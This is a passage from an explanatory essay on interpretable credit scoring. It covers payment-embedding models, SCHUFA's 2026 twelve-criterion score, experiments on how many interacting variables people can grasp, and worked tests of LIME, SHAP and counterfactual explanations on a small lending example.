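All these comparisons start from a table that somebody has to make. When an analyst turns Marta's 92,000 entries into 30 named attributes, most of the information is lost before any model is applied. If simple and complex models then perform equally well, that result covers only the 30 attributes, and the discarded information may have included something useful.

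*TransactionGPT* (2025) argues that neural networks designed for text or ordinary time series don't suit payments well. Payment records are database rows made up mostly of numbers and category codes, and the codes carry less meaning than words do. The records also come in sequences, and a payment network needs answers fast enough to stop a fraudulent purchase.

A model of this kind first turns each attribute of a payment, such as the merchant or the amount, into a list of numbers and combines the lists. It then goes through Marta's payments in order, predicting the next one each time. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts the model slightly. To predict well, the model has to keep a summary of her habits, and her embedding is that summary after her latest payment. A simpler model can then predict defaults or fraud from this embedding, as at Revolut.

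Visa trained its model, *TREASURE*, on 24 months of payments, checked it on the 25th month during development, and tested it on the final month. During training, the model predicts all sixteen changing attributes of the next payment and two signals about the current one. The test measures how often its first guess for the merchant, city, country and type of business is right, and how far off the amount is. By Visa's own measurements, performance improved both with more training data and with a larger network.

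This supports Breiman's side, because it means size still helps on this kind of data. But Visa measured the benefit on a different task from lending. Someone who buys the same lunch every day is easy to predict, but may or may not repay a loan. Visa also used an in-house metric to measure how well the model detects abnormal behaviour, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare the result with anyone else's.

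In credit, companies report modest gains over older models, such as the self-measured 1.25 percent in *Your Spending Needs Attention*. Rudin would probably say that such comparisons are unfair to simple models. She argues that if a pattern is strong enough for a black box to use, an interpretable model might find it too, if given suitable attributes. A bank could look for the customers on whom the large network does better and try to work out a named attribute that closes the gap. This would not always work, because a pattern spread thinly over thousands of payments may have no name. The bank would then have to decide whether a 1.25 percent gain justifies using a model that nobody can read.

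### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

On 17 March 2026, Germany's main credit agency, a private company called SCHUFA, replaced its main scores with one that people can add up themselves. The change affects almost the whole adult population. According to Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa*, the agency holds data on about 68 million people and receives about 340,000 enquiries a day from companies. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, calls the new score one of the most significant changes to consumer credit scoring in Germany in recent years.

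SCHUFA's old system was hard to follow partly because it had so many scores and factors. When SCHUFA presented its plans, heise online's *NextGen Scoring* reported that the agency had well over 50 scores, including six for whole industries and others made for individual customers. Consumers who asked for their data saw a separate "basic score", which the chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, said played no role in decisions. Applying for a credit card could affect a score through six factors whose effects depended on one another, so SCHUFA's online simulator could often show only that the result depended on the individual case.

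News reports often describe the SCHUFA score as going from 250 attributes to 12. According to *The new SCHUFA score*, a page by the bank BBVA, the old score was based on about 250 data points. BIIA, a trade association for business information, instead reports that SCHUFA chose the twelve from 250 possible criteria, which doesn't mean the old score used all 250. More than 50 scores were in use, so there was probably no single number of attributes.

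The new scale runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA says the score is the sum of the points for the twelve criteria. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the maximum number of points for each criterion.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | People with none on record |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | People with no enquiry |
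| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | People with one at most |
| Age of current address | 94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years or more |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years or more |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 66 | People with none |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | People with no loan or a short one |
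| Mortgage | 55 | People who have one |
| Identity check | 38 | People who have passed one |
| Age of newest credit line | 36 | Two years or more, or no credit line |
| Status of instalment loan | 19 | People who have repaid one properly |

The maximums add up to 999. The lowest score is 100 because even someone with a settled default gets at least 100 points for that criterion, according to SCHUFA's page about defaults. Someone with an unsettled default gets no score, and neither do minors or people about whom SCHUFA has too little information. Scores from 776 count as excellent, from 709 as good and from 642 as acceptable. According to mobiFlip, about 62 percent of people with a rating are in the top band.

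Suppose a customer has full points except that she has no mortgage and moved last month. She loses 55 points for the missing mortgage and 94 for the move, which leaves her with 850, still an excellent score. If she has also taken out three new accounts or credit cards within the year, she loses another 117 and drops to 733, which is good. She loses 94 points for the move with or without the new accounts. In the small lending table, five and 30 were both defensible answers to how many points Marta had lost for a new account. Here there is only one answer, because SCHUFA has removed the interactions.

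SCHUFA also changed its score so that each criterion affects it in only one direction. André Muhle, who heads the department responsible, illustrated the earlier problem with bank contracts. Up to five contracts hardly affected the risk, but the sixth made the score worse. A rule that more new loans always mean fewer points is easier to remember. SCHUFA considered using artificial intelligence but kept logistic regression because the results would otherwise be harder to explain. The old scores therefore already came from a type of model that textbooks call interpretable, yet few people outside SCHUFA could follow them.

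### What the simplification cost

Muhle of SCHUFA told journalists that he expected the new score to predict about as well as the old industry scores, because two effects would cancel out. He said the old scores dated from 2016 and rested on 2014 data, and that people had since begun to use comparison websites and small loans much more. Accounting for this change would by itself have improved the predictions significantly, he added. But SCHUFA also dropped criteria that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, which made the score worse at separating good risks from bad.

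If that is right, SCHUFA kept its accuracy while simplifying its score, but a score with the old criteria and interactions, fitted to the new data, would have predicted better. This kind of comparison matters for the dispute between Breiman and Rudin, and on SCHUFA's account it supports Breiman. The heise online report gives no figure for the accuracy lost through simplification or gained from the new data. Muhle was also speaking before the final model existed, when SCHUFA still hoped to launch it at the end of 2024, and he promised an external scientific assessment.

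The finished score doesn't show which changes helped prediction and which only made the score easier to explain. For example, SCHUFA says that it cut the weight of enquiries from 40 percent in the old bank score to about 20 percent, and several enquiries within 28 days now count as one. The 20 percent figure is consistent with the table, where the two criteria for enquiries make up 216 of the 999 points. The change made the score fairer to people who compare offers, and it may also have made it more accurate, because an enquiry is now a weaker sign of financial trouble than it once was.

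Banks are in a good position to test whether the new score is less accurate than the old one. Birkholz expected them to need two or three years to switch, and thought some might run both scores side by side, using one for decisions and the other as a check. Such a bank would have both scores for the same customers and would later know who had repaid. If it published how many people defaulted in each band of each score, that would settle the argument about accuracy quite quickly.

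vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, criticises the score on other grounds, drawing on complaints that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 available and no debts had a score of 695, which is only acceptable. Others had an excellent rating under the old system and a much worse one under the new, although their finances hadn't changed. The federation chose striking cases and says that they don't show how common such problems are. The cases also don't test whether the score predicts defaults.

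Some people whose SCHUFA scores fell complained that they couldn't find out why. The current formula is public, but its twelve criteria explain only a person's present score. SCHUFA calculated the old score differently, so people would also need the old formula to understand the fall.

Other complaints came from people who understood the rule and objected to it. A man in Hesse asked (in German), "What has my flat got to do with my finances?" SCHUFA answers that, statistically, people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to have payment difficulties. Selbst and Barocas call this a nonintuitive pattern, and adding up the points doesn't make it more intuitive. In conference slides, Blasek (2025) welcomed the greater clarity about which criteria count and by how much. But she asked whether people are moving from one black box into the next if the only reason for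 a criterion is "our statistics".

She also noted that SCHUFA no longer uses a person's age or the neighbourhood of their address. A 22-year-old in Saxony still complained that he was penalised for being young, and the table partly supports his complaint. To get full points for their oldest bank contract, a person must have held it for 20 years, and SCHUFA counts contracts that involve a credit risk, such as overdrafts, credit cards and loans. Since these are normally for adults, hardly anyone under 38 can reach 999. An outsider can work this out in a minute from the published criteria, but couldn't have done so with the old scores.

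The reform may also have left some of the old complexity in place. From the beginning, SCHUFA excluded from it the scores made for individual companies. At the end of September 2026, ntv's *Bericht* (2026) covered an investigation according to which the agency still uses "invisible" scores. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request, though SCHUFA rejects the charge that it lacks transparency. Lenders also have their own information, such as income. If many of them order extra data to go with the twelve criteria, their continued use of the new score is weak evidence that it predicts well enough alone.

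## Experiments on how much of a model people can take in

SCHUFA cut its score to twelve criteria and removed the interactions between them. Removing the interactions probably did more to help people who want to follow their score. Anyone can look up twelve separate numbers one at a time, but to understand an interaction, a person has to consider all its variables together. In experiments, people began to struggle at four variables and did no better than chance at five.

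### Four variables at once

The psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues measured this limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Each problem gave participants a set of bar graphs and an incomplete description, which they had to complete to match the graphs. The 30 participants were academics, including graduate students, who were used to interpreting such data. The researchers made up the data for the problems, and every variable had two values.

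Some of the problems were about cakes. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and prefer them more strongly when the cakes are carrot than when they are chocolate. This takes four bars to show. In a three-way interaction, the gap between carrot and chocolate also depends on whether the cakes have icing, which takes eight bars. A four-way interaction adds a difference between rich and low-fat cakes and takes 16 bars. Halford described four-way interactions as "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars" in *How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005).

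Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release about the study, they also became less confident as the problems grew, and made remarks such as "I kept losing information". Halford and his colleagues concluded that people can relate at most four variables to one another at once.

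More variables also mean more bars and more text, which alone could slow people down. The researchers therefore compared each four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions, so that both problems had 16 bars and about the same amount to read.

They also had to stop participants from simplifying the problems. *Planning Following Stroke*, which uses Halford's theory, describes two common ways of doing so. People can segment a task by breaking it into steps and doing one at a time, or chunk it by treating several things as one. For example, speed is distance divided by time, but a driver reads it as the position of a single pointer. If participants could have used either method, the experiment would have measured how good they were at simplifying. An interaction is hard to segment because no smaller group of its variables contains the answer, and participants had no ready-made chunks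 because the problems were unfamiliar.

The arithmetic of an interaction is much easier than the task. In the small lending table, the interaction between the missed payment and the new account is the score with both, minus the scores with only one of them, plus the score with neither:

10 − 40 − 45 + 50 = −25

For k yes/no attributes, the same calculation has 2ᵏ terms, half of them with a minus sign. A five-way interaction has 32 terms, which Marta's loan officer could add up on a calculator in a few minutes. Halford's limit applies to what people can grasp at once, and a person can compute a number without grasping how it came about.

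Halford also told his university that people could not understand the world if it had five dimensions. Results from 30 people reading bar graphs are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and mathematicians routinely work with five dimensions by writing things down. More usefully, he warned that overloaded workers may fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves some factors out, and so make the wrong decision. A loan officer, for example, might do this without noticing.

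The limit also explains why SCHUFA's old scores were so hard to follow, since the six interdependent factors behind a credit card application are more than the academics in Halford's study could handle. Even a score with 50 criteria would be tedious rather than hard to follow if the criteria didn't interact.

*Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (2022) repeats part of the experiment with 86 college students, most of whom knew little about interactions beforehand. They saw worked examples and practised with feedback, then solved two problems of each kind, choosing from four answers.

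| Problem | Students with both right | One right | Neither right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 75 | 8 | 3 | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 65 | 14 | 7 | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 63 | 18 | 5 | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 50 | 23 | 13 | 65 seconds |

Accuracy again dropped from three-way to four-way interactions, but the students still got 72 percent of the four-way problems right, when guessing would have given about 25 percent. Four variables are therefore difficult but manageable for many people after a short lesson. The experiment had no five-way problems, so the evidence for a collapse at five still comes mainly from Halford's 30 participants.

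How far accuracy falls also seems to depend on the task and the time available. In another experiment in the same paper, 215 students had up to 12 seconds to work out which shape was missing from a grid. They were right 90 percent of the time when they had to combine one row with one column, and 60 percent when they had to combine several. But when students put letters in order from written clues, with no time limit, their average score fell only from 9.7 out of 10 on three-way problems to 9.5 on four-way problems, which took them about 60 percent longer. Ordering letters may be easier to break into parts than reading an interaction, but the result suggests that an auditor with a week can understand more than a loan officer with five minutes.

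### Working through a model by hand

Simulatability is how well a person can work out a model's result for a given input. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, measured it for a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three nodes in its hidden layer. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried.

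Every participant worked with all three kinds of model. They followed a diagram for the tree and filled in a worksheet for the logistic regression, multiplying each attribute by a weight, adding up the results and putting the total into a formula. The neural network required a similar calculation for every node. The researchers then changed one attribute slightly and asked for the new result. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.

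| Model | Right for the original input | Right after the change | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

All the questions had yes-or-no answers, so these figures overstate how many people could do the task. If everyone who couldn't do it guessed, and a share p of all answers was right, then the share of people who could do it was 2p − 1. For the original input, that is about 54 percent for the tree, 27 percent for the logistic regression and 20 percent for the network. After the change, it is 7 percent for the network, a result that Slack and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish from guessing.

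These models had at most five attributes. The researchers had planned to include ten, but dropped the idea because people took too long in a pilot study.

Textbooks call logistic regression interpretable, so its result is surprisingly poor, but the worksheet made the task harder than necessary. It told participants to calculate

1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total))

and answer yes if the result was above 0.5. The result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so they could have skipped the formula and looked at the sign. SCHUFA's score also comes from logistic regression, but consumers only have to add whole numbers. They would probably do better than Slack's participants, even with more than twice as many attributes.

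Slack and colleagues also tried to find a measure of difficulty that would work for any model by counting the operations a computer performs to reach a result. Each test in a tree counts as three operations: reading the attribute, comparing it with the cut-off and checking whether the path has ended. The end of the path adds two more, so a path with d tests takes 3d + 2 operations, or 17 for five tests and 32 for ten. People took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy clearly fell for trees but showed no clear trend within the other two kinds of model.

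The participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and some spent more than half an hour on a single one. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with anything above about 100 operations. They add that only neural networks were that large in their experiment, so the difficulty could come from the kind of model rather than its size. Counted the same way, a boosted model with 1,000 trees and three tests on each path takes about 12,000 operations, so nobody is going to check Marta's score by hand.

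Slack and colleagues treat success at these tasks as the minimum for calling a model interpretable. Their example is a defence lawyer who wants to check that a client's risk score is correct and to argue about how much a small change would matter. But a participant can fill in every box on a worksheet correctly without knowing why the model weights one attribute so heavily.

### Longer rules and new terms

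Many interpretable models are sets of rules, and two experiments measured which features of a rule set slow people down. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online. Participants read rules about what an invented alien likes to eat, or which medicine it needs, and then said whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. The researchers used aliens so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people and added two tasks, in which participants made the recommendation themselves or said whether changing a fact would affect whether a recommendation was right.

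The table shows how each change affected the time people needed for a correct answer. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds more | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds more |
| One more newly defined concept | 4.6 to 8.4 seconds more | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds more |
| Concepts spelled out in the rules instead of defined separately | 11.8 to 15.3 seconds less | 7.9 to 13 seconds less |

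Longer rules made people slower but hardly less accurate. At 3.5 seconds a line, a set of 1,000 rules would take about an hour, although neither experiment tested more than ten lines plus definitions. Length therefore seems to be a different kind of obstacle from a five-way interaction, where Halford's participants failed even though they could see the graphs the whole time.

The accuracy figures need some caution, because both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. That left 452 of the 600 people in the earlier experiment and 367 of the 900 in the later one. Many of the others were probably rushing to get paid, but some may not have understood the rules. The results apply to people who could already follow a short set of rules.

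People were faster when the rules repeated a whole condition than when the rules defined a concept once and then used only its name, for example by stating that an alien's coughing means "windy". The researchers had expected the defined concepts to save time. The result is still compatible with the idea that chunking helps. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* points out that chunking depends on learning. "Water" is a convenient label for a combination of hydrogen and oxygen because people already know the word. The participants met each new concept in only one problem. A customer who first reads the term "default" in a refusal letter is in much the same position, unlike a loan officer who has used it for ten years.

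Questions about changes were harder than the others. In the part of the later experiment that varied the length of the rules, these questions took people 14 to 21 seconds longer than making a recommendation, and people got fewer of them right. Participants in Slack's experiment had similar trouble with the neural network. Marta's question is one of these harder ones, because she wants to know what would have happened if one fact about her had been different.

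A model's layout can matter too. Huysmans and colleagues compared tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to Narayanan and colleagues' summary, people working on credit scoring preferred decision tables and answered more accurately with them. A decision table gives the result for each combination of attributes, like the four rows of the small lending table, so a reader only has to find one row. But tables are also among the first formats to become impractical as attributes are added, because ten yes/no attributes take 1,024 rows unless some can be merged.

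Another way to shorten rules is to group values. A single rule can cover people who live in California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon and are married or divorced. Without grouping, this takes eight rules, one for each combination of state and marital status. Wang (2017), in *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, tested such rules on 66 students from a machine-learning class, who used five kinds of rule model to predict credit card defaults. The students took less than half as long with grouped values as with either of two older methods.

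Most of that gain probably didn't come from the grouping. Another model in the test had ungrouped rules but, like Wang's, came from a method that favours small models. Students were only slightly slower with it, and these two models had the highest accuracy. The models from the older methods averaged 23 and 35 conditions, compared with ten for Wang's and 17 for the small ungrouped model. Wang developed the winning method, so a test by someone else would be stronger evidence.

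The students made the most mistakes with an ordered list of rules joined by "else if". Wang suspects that the order was the problem, since a rule in such a list applies only if none of the earlier ones do. But the three rules that Rudin compared with COMPAS all predict an arrest, so a reader can check them in any order.

Wang's case for using few attributes rests partly on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. But that estimate is about memory, and someone with the rules on paper doesn't have to remember them. A model's size is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is to understand. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) criticises algorithms that use low complexity as their only measure of comprehensibility, because this can produce models too simple to be either accurate or comprehensible. Lage and colleagues cite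 studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand, but also an experiment on house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which longer explanations made a model harder to simulate.

### Teaching people what a program has learned

The participants in these experiments had only minutes to get used to a model. People who work with one for years might learn much more. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed judging learning programs partly by what people can learn from them. His weak criterion requires only that a program's predictions improve as it receives more data. Under his strong criterion, the program must also express what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. His ultra-strong criterion also requires that people taught those rules perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

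A boosted model can easily meet the weak criterion. A points table also meets the strong one, but only an experiment with people can show whether it meets the ultra-strong one.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2018 with Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples. Participants could not work out the relation behind a set of examples, but they could apply it correctly once they had Metagol's definition. So people can understand and use some patterns they would not have found themselves. This is encouraging for data mining, because analysts often use a computer when they can't spot a pattern themselves.

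Metagol's output was short enough to read, however, so the experiment provides no evidence about patterns that can't be stated briefly, which by the counting argument include nearly all conceivable rules. The researchers also found that rules were harder to understand when they used arbitrary symbols for intermediate concepts, and "Entry 212" in a customer's embedding is also an arbitrary symbol.

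Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tried to teach people chess concepts from AlphaZero, a neural network that doesn't express its knowledge in rules. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. The researchers developed a method for extracting these concepts from the network and selected positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters worked on the positions, and their solutions improved.

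Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't have but can learn. This seems plausible for the concepts they tested. The result is important because it means people can be taught a pattern found in an opaque network, even if no one has ever put it into words.

But four players are a very small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with that kind of puzzle. The grandmasters had trained for decades, so they already knew many of the chunks they needed. The study also couldn't test concepts that the method had failed to extract. A player who finds better moves in certain positions doesn't necessarily know how AlphaZero chooses its moves in general.

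Chess is also well suited to teaching, because a grandmaster can analyse a suggested move and see within minutes why it works. If a bank showed a loan officer 20 past customers who illustrated a pattern in its embeddings, the officer would have to wait months or years to find out whether the next such customer defaulted. Even then, one default would prove little, because it might be chance. Marta is even less likely to learn this way, because she won't apply for enough loans to practise.

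### How far grouping, practice and assistants can help

Chunking can bring a large interaction within Halford's limit, but it hides how the combined variables separately affect the result. Suppose the loan officer calls the combination of a missed payment and a new account a "double warning". Applicants with a double warning all score 10, so the officer can work out their score from the label alone. Applicants without one score 50, 45 or 40, and since the pass mark is 42, the officer can't tell from the label which of them will be refused. *Planning Following Stroke* describes the same loss, using speed as an example. A driver can read the current speed from the pointer on the dial, but the pointer doesn't show how speed changes with distance or time.

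A chunk loses no information if the rest of the model treats everyone in it alike. Four yes/no attributes produce 16 combinations. If two of them affect the prediction only through the double warning, the officer can replace them with that one label and consider eight combinations instead. This depends on the model, so someone has to check it before the bank teaches the label to its staff.

Practice seems to help people use the capacity they have. With a short lesson, most of the students in the 2022 experiment could handle at least some four-way interactions. Half the students had warmed up by inventing analogies between distant subjects, while the others only judged analogies. Those who invented analogies solved four-way problems in about 60 seconds, compared with 70 for the others, but they didn't get significantly more answers right.

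Even someone who could understand every four-way interaction would need a long time to go through them all. Thirty attributes can form 27,405 groups of four, which would take about twelve 40-hour weeks at the students' average of 65 seconds per problem. Most of these interactions are likely to be negligible in any real lending model, and a computer could pick out the largest. But the reader would then depend on that selection, and many small interactions can still add up to a large effect on one customer's score.

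None of these experiments gave people an assistant they could question. A language model able to run the bank's model could do the arithmetic that so many of Slack's participants failed at. Marta could ask what her score would have been without the missed payment, and then without the new account. In effect, the assistant would segment the problem for her. This should help most with long rules, which mainly slow people down.

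It would help less with an interaction among five attributes, because each answer covers only one of the 32 combinations. If Marta asked about them all, she would have to relate 32 scores to one another. Halford's five-way problems also had 32 bars, and the academics who took part did no better than chance on them.

The assistant could instead sum up the pattern in a sentence, using words Marta already knows. She would find this much easier to follow, but the sentence might leave out cases, as the "double warning" does, or be wrong about the model altogether. She could check this only by comparing the sentence with more of the model's results, which would require access to the model or help from someone who has it.

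## Tests of explanations produced after the model has decided

An assistant that sums up a lending model in a sentence for Marta gives her an after-the-fact explanation, in which a separate method accounts for a result once the model exists. Several such methods work on any model, however large. The small lending table is useful for testing them because its four rows describe the model completely, so any reader can check an explanation against them. Applicants score 50 with neither mark on their record, 45 with only a new account, 40 with only a missed payment and 10 with both. The passing score is 42, and Marta, who has both marks, scores 10.

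### A simple model fitted around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The program makes thousands of copies of a customer's record with some of her facts removed at random and runs the bank's model on each copy. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

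Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a copy, f(z) is the score from the bank's model and g(z) is the score from the simple one. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the customer. Usually g is a weighted sum with a fixed maximum number of attributes, so that people can read it.

Marta has only two facts to remove, so there are four possible copies, and the fit takes a few minutes by hand. The result depends on how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less like her.

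| Weight of a copy for each fact removed | Missed payment | New account | Fitted score for Marta (true score 10) | Fitted score with neither mark (true score 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | −22.5 | −17.5 | 16.3 | 56.3 |
| Falls to a half | −26.7 | −21.7 | 12.8 | 61.1 |
| Falls to a tenth | −32.7 | −27.7 | 10.2 | 70.7 |

LIME attributes a loss of 22.5 to nearly 33 points to the missed payment, depending on a setting that she will probably never hear about. If the weight falls even faster, the numbers for the two facts approach −35 and −30, which match the points she would gain by removing one fact and keeping the other. Together they come to 65 points, but removing both facts gains her only 40, because each number includes the whole 25-point interaction. A weighted sum has no separate term for an interaction, so LIME includes it in the numbers for the individual facts.

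Ribeiro and his co-authors warned that if a model bends sharply even close to the case in question, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits and showing users the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

A rough explanation can still be useful to an analyst. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that classified newsgroup messages as Christianity or atheism, with 94 percent accuracy on messages it had not been trained on. LIME showed that the program relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. An analyst can see from this, without knowing the exact weights,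 that the program will fail on other messages.

### Dividing up the lost points

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The share of attribute i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of attributes, S runs through every group of attributes that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and f(S) is the score when the model has only the facts in S. In other words, one adds Marta's facts to an empty record in every possible order and averages how much the score changes when fact i goes in. With two facts there are two orders:

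Missed payment: ½ × [(40 − 50) + (10 − 45)] = −22.5

New account: ½ × [(45 − 50) + (10 − 40)] = −17.5

The shares add up to the 40 points she lost. Each contains the points for that fact alone (10 and 5) and half of the interaction. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each attribute one number and add the numbers up, only this one has all three of the following properties. The shares add up to the model's actual result, an absent attribute gets nothing, and an attribute's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the attribute contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee all three, and in the table above its fitted score for Marta is wrong in every row.

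The division is fair in a precise sense, but it is a poor guide to what Marta should do.

| Change to Marta's record | Score suggested by the shares | Actual score | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the missed payment | 32.5 | 45 | Loan |
| Remove the new account | 27.5 | 40 | Refusal |
| Remove both | 50 | 50 | Loan |

If Marta reads the shares as points she could win back, she will think that neither change is enough. She would be right about a different lender, one that subtracts 22.5 points for a missed payment and 17.5 for a new account, with no interaction between them. That lender would refuse her after either change. Its shares would be exactly the same, so Marta can't tell from them which lender she is dealing with.

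The shares also explain her score rather than the refusal she asked about. At a pass mark of 42, the new account never changes a decision, because applicants who have missed a payment fail and all others pass, whether or not they have a new account. If the bank applies the same formula to the decision, counting a loan as 1 and a refusal as 0, the missed payment gets a share of −1 and the new account gets zero. So a letter that attributes 44 percent of her lost points to the new account would be right about the score but badly misleading about the refusal.

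The shares also depend on whom Marta is compared with. The calculation above starts from an applicant with neither mark, but SHAP normally starts from the average score over a set of records. Suppose that 40 percent of the people in that set have missed a payment, 10 percent have a new account, and the two are unrelated. The average score is then 44.5, and Marta's shares are −14.25 for the missed payment and −20.25 for the new account. Neither the model nor her record has changed, but the account now looks like the bigger problem because new accounts are rarer in this group than missed payments.

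Larger models need further shortcuts. Thirty attributes form more than a billion groups, so programs use a sample of them. Most models also can't handle a record with blanks, so the program fills the gaps with values from other customers. If it ignores how attributes are related, it will test impossible customers, such as a 19-year-old with a 20-year-old bank account. The program can instead use only values that are plausible given the known facts. But then an attribute the model never uses can receive a large share, because it helps predict one the model does use.

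### The nearest applicant who would have passed

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing anything. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it partly because European data-protection law had raised the question of how to explain complex systems to ordinary people. Their example is an applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such a statement, a program looks for an altered record x′ that minimises

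λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real record, y′ is the result the person wants and d is the distance between the two records. The program raises λ until the model's result is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and her co-authors suggest adding up the changes in all attributes, after dividing each by how much that attribute typically varies between people. This tends to produce answers in which only one or two attributes change.

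For Marta, this method again identifies the missed payment. It is the only one of the three that directly shows her what made the difference, but she learns nothing about the account. She can't undo a missed payment, and she might reasonably hope to pass once her account is no longer new. She would then score 40, which is still two points short. An auditor would also not learn that the combination takes off 25 extra points.

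The nearest record depends on how one measures distance, and Wachter and colleagues show how much this matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades (GPA) and law school admission test (LSAT) scores. They then asked what input values would have given each of five students an average prediction. The table shows the results for two students under three distance measures.

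| Distance measure | Student with GPA 2.7 and LSAT 18.3, white | Student with GPA 2.4 and LSAT 28.5, black |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, not adjusted for scale | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6 | GPA 4.8, LSAT 29.4, white |
| Squared changes, adjusted for scale | GPA 2.9, LSAT 34.1 | GPA 2.6, LSAT 35.7, white |
| Absolute changes, adjusted for scale | GPA 2.7, LSAT 34.9 | GPA 2.4, LSAT 35.8, white |

All six answers are correct about the network, but nobody can achieve a GPA of 8.4. The right-hand column is also the paper's most valuable result, because it shows that the network's prediction depended on race. Anyone who read the counterfactuals could easily see this without knowing the network's 941 weights.

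Even with a fixed measure of distance, there may be many equally good answers. Suppose an applicant has seven marks against her, each worth six points, and is ten points short. Removing any two marks would be enough, and there are 21 such pairs. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what they are able to change. That is sensible, but someone has to choose which ones to give. A lender that would rather not discuss one of the seven marks can choose from the 15 pairs that leave it out, without telling the applicant anything false.

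Their method also changes one attribute while holding the others constant, but an applicant who raises her income by changing jobs may lose points for having just started a new one. They accept this simplification, arguing that lenders would find it extremely hard to build and explain a model of how a person's circumstances affect one another.

### What attributions can't reveal

The two lenders with identical Shapley shares are an example of a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, later published in PNAS), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied all methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between this person's result and the average result in a comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its attributes, each attribute gets the share it would get on its own.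 SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference case to the real one.

The problem is easiest to see in a model whose only attribute is income. Completeness then requires income's share to equal Marta's score minus the average score. If both are 60, the share is zero, yet another thousand euros might raise her score by ten points, lower it, or leave it unchanged. Marta wants to know how the model behaves near her own income, but the share depends on how it treats everyone else.

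Bilodeau and his co-authors proved that this happens with more attributes too. One can pick any behaviour of the model near Marta and any share for income, and some model will have both. Someone who sees only the shares therefore can't reliably tell a model in which more income helps from one in which it hurts. They state this as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is the lowest chance that a reader will recognise a model of the first kind, whichever model of that kind it is, and sensitivity is the same for the second kind. Tossing a coin gives 50 percent for both. Always guessing that income helps gives a specificity of 100 percent and a sensitivity of 0. Under the theorem, no way of reading the shares guarantees a total above 100 percent.

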